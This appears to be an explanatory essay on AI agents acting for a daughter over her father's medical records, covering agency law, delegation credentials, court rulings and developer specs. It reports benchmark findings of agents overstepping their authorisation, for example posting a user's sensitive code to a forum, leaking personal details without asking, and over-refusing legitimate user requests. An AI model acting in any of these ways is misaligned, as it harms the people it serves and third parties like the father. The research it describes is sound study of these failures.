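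Apparent authority protects outsiders. Suppose the father introduced his daughter to his clinic as the person who handles his paperwork, and let her do so for years. The clinic may reasonably follow her instructions even after he privately tells her to stop, because his conduct led the staff to trust her. She can't create apparent authority by announcing that she has it, because the staff's belief in her authority has to be traceable to him. Her chat message is therefore no evidence of apparent authority, but it is some evidence of actual authority, since most people who say such things are telling the truth.

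A third party who loses money by relying on a false claim of authority can generally recover it from the person who made the claim, but this doesn't help a father whose records have already gone to a stranger on his daughter's word. If he approves a contract afterwards, it usually counts as though he had authorised it from the start. Approving a disclosure afterwards can excuse his daughter, but it can't retrieve the records.

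Someone who acts for another usually needs permission to let a third person make decisions in her place, though she may use helpers for mechanical tasks. So the daughter can let software press "send", but she probably can't let it choose which of her father's records to share. Ordinary authority also generally ends when the represented person loses capacity, unless a document such as a durable power of attorney says that it continues. An AI agent can't rely on a five-year-old email from the father saying "you handle my medical stuff" if he now has advanced dementia.

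### What a delegation credential proves

A clinic's website can't interview the daughter, so it relies on credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes how these work for agents. The agent asks for access, and a login service checks the user's identity. The service shows her the requested permissions, and she approves or refuses. If she approves, it issues an access token, a piece of data that the agent presents with each request. The website checks the token and allows only what it covers.

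South writes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, which makes it hard to establish later who did what. South wants to replace this impersonation with explicit delegation, in which one field of the token, usually labelled "sub" for subject, identifies the user who gave the authority. Another field, such as "act" for actor, identifies the agent using it.

A token of this kind is good evidence that the daughter sent the agent. Whether it is also evidence about her father depends on whose account it is tied to.

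| How the agent gets in | User the clinic sees | Does the clinic see the agent? | What the clinic learns about the father's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter's ordinary account | The daughter | Yes | Nothing |
| An account that the father asked the clinic to open for her | The daughter | Yes | He lets her see his records, though perhaps not send them on |
| Permission that the father gave the agent himself | The father | Yes | He authorised the agent, within the limits he approved |
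| The father's password | The father | No | Nothing reliable, though the request seems to come from him |

Families often share passwords, so the last case is probably common. It is also the most dangerous, because the login passes the clinic's check even though the father isn't the one logging in. An agent that knows it is working for the daughter shouldn't log in as her father to release his records, even if she has his password and means well.

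South describes a chain of credentials in which agents hand parts of a job to other agents. Each step narrows the permission, and the last website can verify the whole path back to the original user. If a father authorized his daughter and she then authorized an agent, a similar chain would show that she may decide for him. A chain that starts with the daughter proves only that she sent the agent.

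Withdrawing permission is harder. If the father changes his mind, South explains, there may be no immediate way to cancel tokens that have already passed down a chain. One remedy is to limit how often a token works. A token that allows one named file to be sent once can't do much damage after he withdraws permission.

South also describes a standard method for sending a request to a person's own device, explaining a proposed action and asking them to approve it, while the agent gets on with other work. In the white paper, that person is the agent's own user, but a clinic could equally use the method to ask the father.

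### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents stay within their users' instructions. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone too far and built 286 tasks from them, in areas such as office work, travel and healthcare. For each task they specified the instruction, what would complete it, and which actions would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent posts her sensitive code there under her account, then reports the correct fix.

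The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three agent programs and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made no real difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they finished the task, so a user who looks only at the result will often miss the violation.

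In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents astray more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6%). This is discouraging for family matters, where an agent is much more likely to deal with a worried daughter in a hurry than with an attacker.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the effort setting and the type of task. Because the agents chose when to ask, this doesn't prove that asking caused the improvement. The simulated user in the test also refused any proposal that went beyond the instruction, whereas a real daughter who has said her father agrees will say so again when asked. Consulting her helps an agent stay within her wishes but does almost nothing to establish what her father wants.

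South warns that people who face a stream of requests start approving them by reflex. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, measured both failures to ask and unnecessary questions by having 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, make bookings for simulated users. Each user had named two personal details that the agent must ask about before sharing. The agents sent such a detail without asking in 22% of episodes. Yet the models that did best overall also asked the fewest unnecessary questions, and a simple rule-based program got everything right without asking any. An agent can therefore ask when it should without bothering the user needlessly, at least where she has written her rules down.

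Liu also found that agents are too willing to fill in forms. Adding two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need raised the share of episodes in which agents sent an unneeded detail from 2.4% to 58%. If a specialist's form has a field for a full medical history, an agent could likewise send one when the specialist needs only a scan.

### Whose side the agent is on

An agent that sends messages for its user must also deal with the people who reply. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which the agent acts for a user while an outsider, played by another model, presses it for information or concessions. One agent, selling a used car for $15,000, had to hide that the seller would accept $12,000. The agent failed if it leaked the information, gave way, or refused something its user was entitled to ask for. Some scenarios involved other people's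 secrets. For example, an agent acting for a witness failed if it told the outsider who else had seen the incident.

Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of runs. Three, including the 2025 model GPT-5, failed in 54% to 75%, mostly by refusing their own users' legitimate requests, and one fell in between. Li and Shi tried to improve the results through written instructions and further training, but found that reducing leaks increased refusals, and vice versa. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills and dispute charges by phone, so his company has an interest in agents being loyal to the customer. The refusals are still a useful warning, because a daughter who has managed her father's appointments for years would find an agent that rejects every request about him useless.

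The written instructions present a different problem, because they tell the agent to treat the outsider as an unverifiable stranger who cannot override the user's briefing. This is sound advice for dealing with a car buyer, but if the father wrote back "I never agreed to this", an agent following it would discount his message as a tactic. Agents need to treat the person whom the user claims to represent differently from an opponent, because that person's word about whether they consented counts for more than the user's.

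There is little research on people in the father's position. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, searched 4,086 records and found 58 studies in which an assistant built for one user involved someone else. They sorted these other people into 123 entries. Most entries were for people who used or talked to the assistant. Only eight covered people who, like the father, were involved because their information was in the user's files.

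Chen and colleagues describe personal agents that accepted superficial signs of identity as proof that someone was their owner, and a case in which an invalid approval led to a booking. Of the 118 risks, researchers had built or tested a response to only 32, had only proposed one for 70, and had offered none for 16. These counts don't measure how often things go wrong. Even so, Chen and colleagues found no tested method that reliably stops an invalid authorisation from leading to a serious action.

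### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Outside controls are weak, so much depends on what developers teach their models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command made up of the spec and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. The father gives no instructions, so he has no place in the chain. The model should still not hurt him, since OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to prevent serious harm "to users or others".

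In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it reorganised the spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a person's instructions are ordinarily the best sign of what they want. Faithfulness to the daughter favours sending the file, but human agency could favour not sending it, because the decision belongs to her father. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for a model to check with him, but doesn't specify when it should.

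Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists three "principals" whose instructions Claude acts on: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Under the constitution, Claude should help its principals while giving weight to other people's interests, and should respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". That phrase is more useful here than a ranking of who gives orders, because the daughter's purview includes her email but not her father's heart condition.

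The constitution has Claude treat instructions from people who are not its principals as information, not as commands. This works well in the father's case. If the agent finds an email from him saying "please don't send my file to anyone", the email shows that what the daughter said about his consent is wrong or out of date, and the agent can recognize this without treating him as a principal.

Weighing someone's interests protects him less than requiring his consent. An agent could weigh the father's privacy against a useful second opinion and decide that he would be better off if it sent the file. But a competent patient has the right to refuse a second opinion that would help him, so the agent shouldn't weigh these interests for him.

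### When a website refuses the agent

A website may object to the daughter's agent even if she has every right to use the site herself. The leading dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, under which a platform can revoke a third party's access even if its users have authorized that access.

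On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out her order. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and the Assistant is a tool. The user's browser sent the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so in the court's view the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant as a navigational aid. The court thought Amazon's claim under a similar California law would probably fail for the same reasons, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), and it sent the case back to the lower court.

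The decision concerns only who "accesses" a computer under two statutes. It doesn't give anyone a right to use an agent, and a platform can still forbid agents in its terms of service and try to block them.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), written before the August ruling, argues that users should have something close to such a right. It proposes that a user who may do something on a website should ordinarily be able to have an agent do it for her, just as she may choose her own browser. Agents would have to identify themselves, and platforms would have to disclose which agents they block and why. A platform could restrict agents to prevent concrete harms such as fraud, overload or the exposure of other people's private data, but not to protect its market position.

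Platforms reply that agents cost them money. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor, and an agent doesn't look at advertisements. Pattison and colleagues answer that the law already lets people block advertisements. That is a fair point about the law, but websites still need funding, and Pattison and colleagues admit they have no complete plan for providing it.

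*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that only certified agents be protected from exclusion by platforms. To be certified, an agent must show that the user authorised it and can revoke that permission, that others can audit what it does, and that it takes no more data than it needs. In the paper's economic model, letting platforms exclude any agent discourages people from building useful ones, while letting users bring in any agent leaves others to bear some of the risks. The simulations illustrate this argument but don't estimate the effects in any real dispute. Still, the idea suits clinics and banks, which have good reasons to be selective about which agents they admit.

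All these proposals concern a user exercising rights that she already has. Pattison and colleagues support their proposal by comparing an agent to a patient's surrogate, whom a hospital can't block without blocking the patient. But a hospital may refuse a surrogate who exceeds her authority, which protects the patient. If Amazon refuses the daughter's agent, the dispute is between her and Amazon, but if her father's clinic refuses it, the clinic may be protecting him, and her permission doesn't remove that reason to refuse.

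If the user is the one who accesses the website, as the appeals court reasoned, then a daughter who uses an AI agent to open her father's records has opened them herself.

### Sending the father's records

Checking with the father about everything would make an agent unbearable to use, but never checking would sometimes lead it to share his information without his consent. Suppose 95 out of 100 users who say "my father agreed" are right. Asking every father first delays 95 families whose father had agreed and prevents five disclosures the father hadn't agreed to. Judged by results alone, sending the file at once is better only if a wrongful disclosure does less than 19 times (95/5) as much harm as a delay. That depends on what is in the file, who gets it and how urgently it is needed.

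At the lowest level, the daughter asks the agent to send her father's list of medicines to the dentist he is seeing tomorrow. He emailed her the list last week and mentioned the appointment. The agent should send only the list and copy her father in so that he can object. His email supports what she says, the dentist has a duty of confidentiality, and a delay could mean that the dentist treats him without knowing he takes blood thinners.

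At the middle level, she wants ten years of his records sent to a new specialist for a second opinion. Disclosing them wrongly would be serious because they may contain things he has never told her, while waiting a few days usually does little harm. So the agent should ask for proof that doesn't depend on her word, such as a message from his own email account or the clinic's record that he has authorised her. A scanned signature is weak proof because she could have pasted it in, and a voice message is weak because software can imitate voices. The six checks for developers apply here too, though a clear message from him naming the records and the specialist would satisfy most of them.

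If a user has no proof that a man agreed to share his medical records, the agent should offer to contact him. It should tell her first, because it works for her and the message would reveal her plans. If she would rather it didn't, it should leave the records alone and not write to him without telling her. The message should name the records, the recipient and the purpose, and go to an address the agent already had, since a dishonest user could supply a false one. If he doesn't reply, the agent should treat that as a no for the time being. It could also draft a request for his clinic to send the file directly, which leaves the decision with people who know him and have a legal duty to protect his records.

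At the highest level, she wants the whole file sent to her lawyer, who is trying to show that her father can no longer manage his money. She may be acting out of love, but her interests conflict with her father's, and he can't undo the disclosure. The agent should decline to send the file, even if she produces a signed form, because she is the wrong person to vouch for his signature. It can explain that her lawyer may ask the court for the records, which would let a judge hear from her father. It can still help her with information that is hers to share, such as by writing down what she has seen.

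The answer changes if a daughter says she speaks for her father and he can't speak for himself. If he is unconscious in an emergency department and a doctor needs to know his allergies, the agent should send them immediately, using contact details for the hospital that it looked up itself. If he has dementia and nothing is urgent, the agent should ask the daughter for the document or court order that gives her authority over his health information, and refer her to the clinic if she has none. It shouldn't try to assess his capacity through a chat. It also shouldn't guess his answer from his old emails, as a preference predictor would, because even a correct guess wouldn't give his daughter authority.

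Whatever the agent does, it should record what it relied on. Its log should distinguish "sent on his daughter's word" from "sent after he confirmed by email." Recording both as "patient consented" would mislead the father, the clinic and any court that later had to decide who was responsible.
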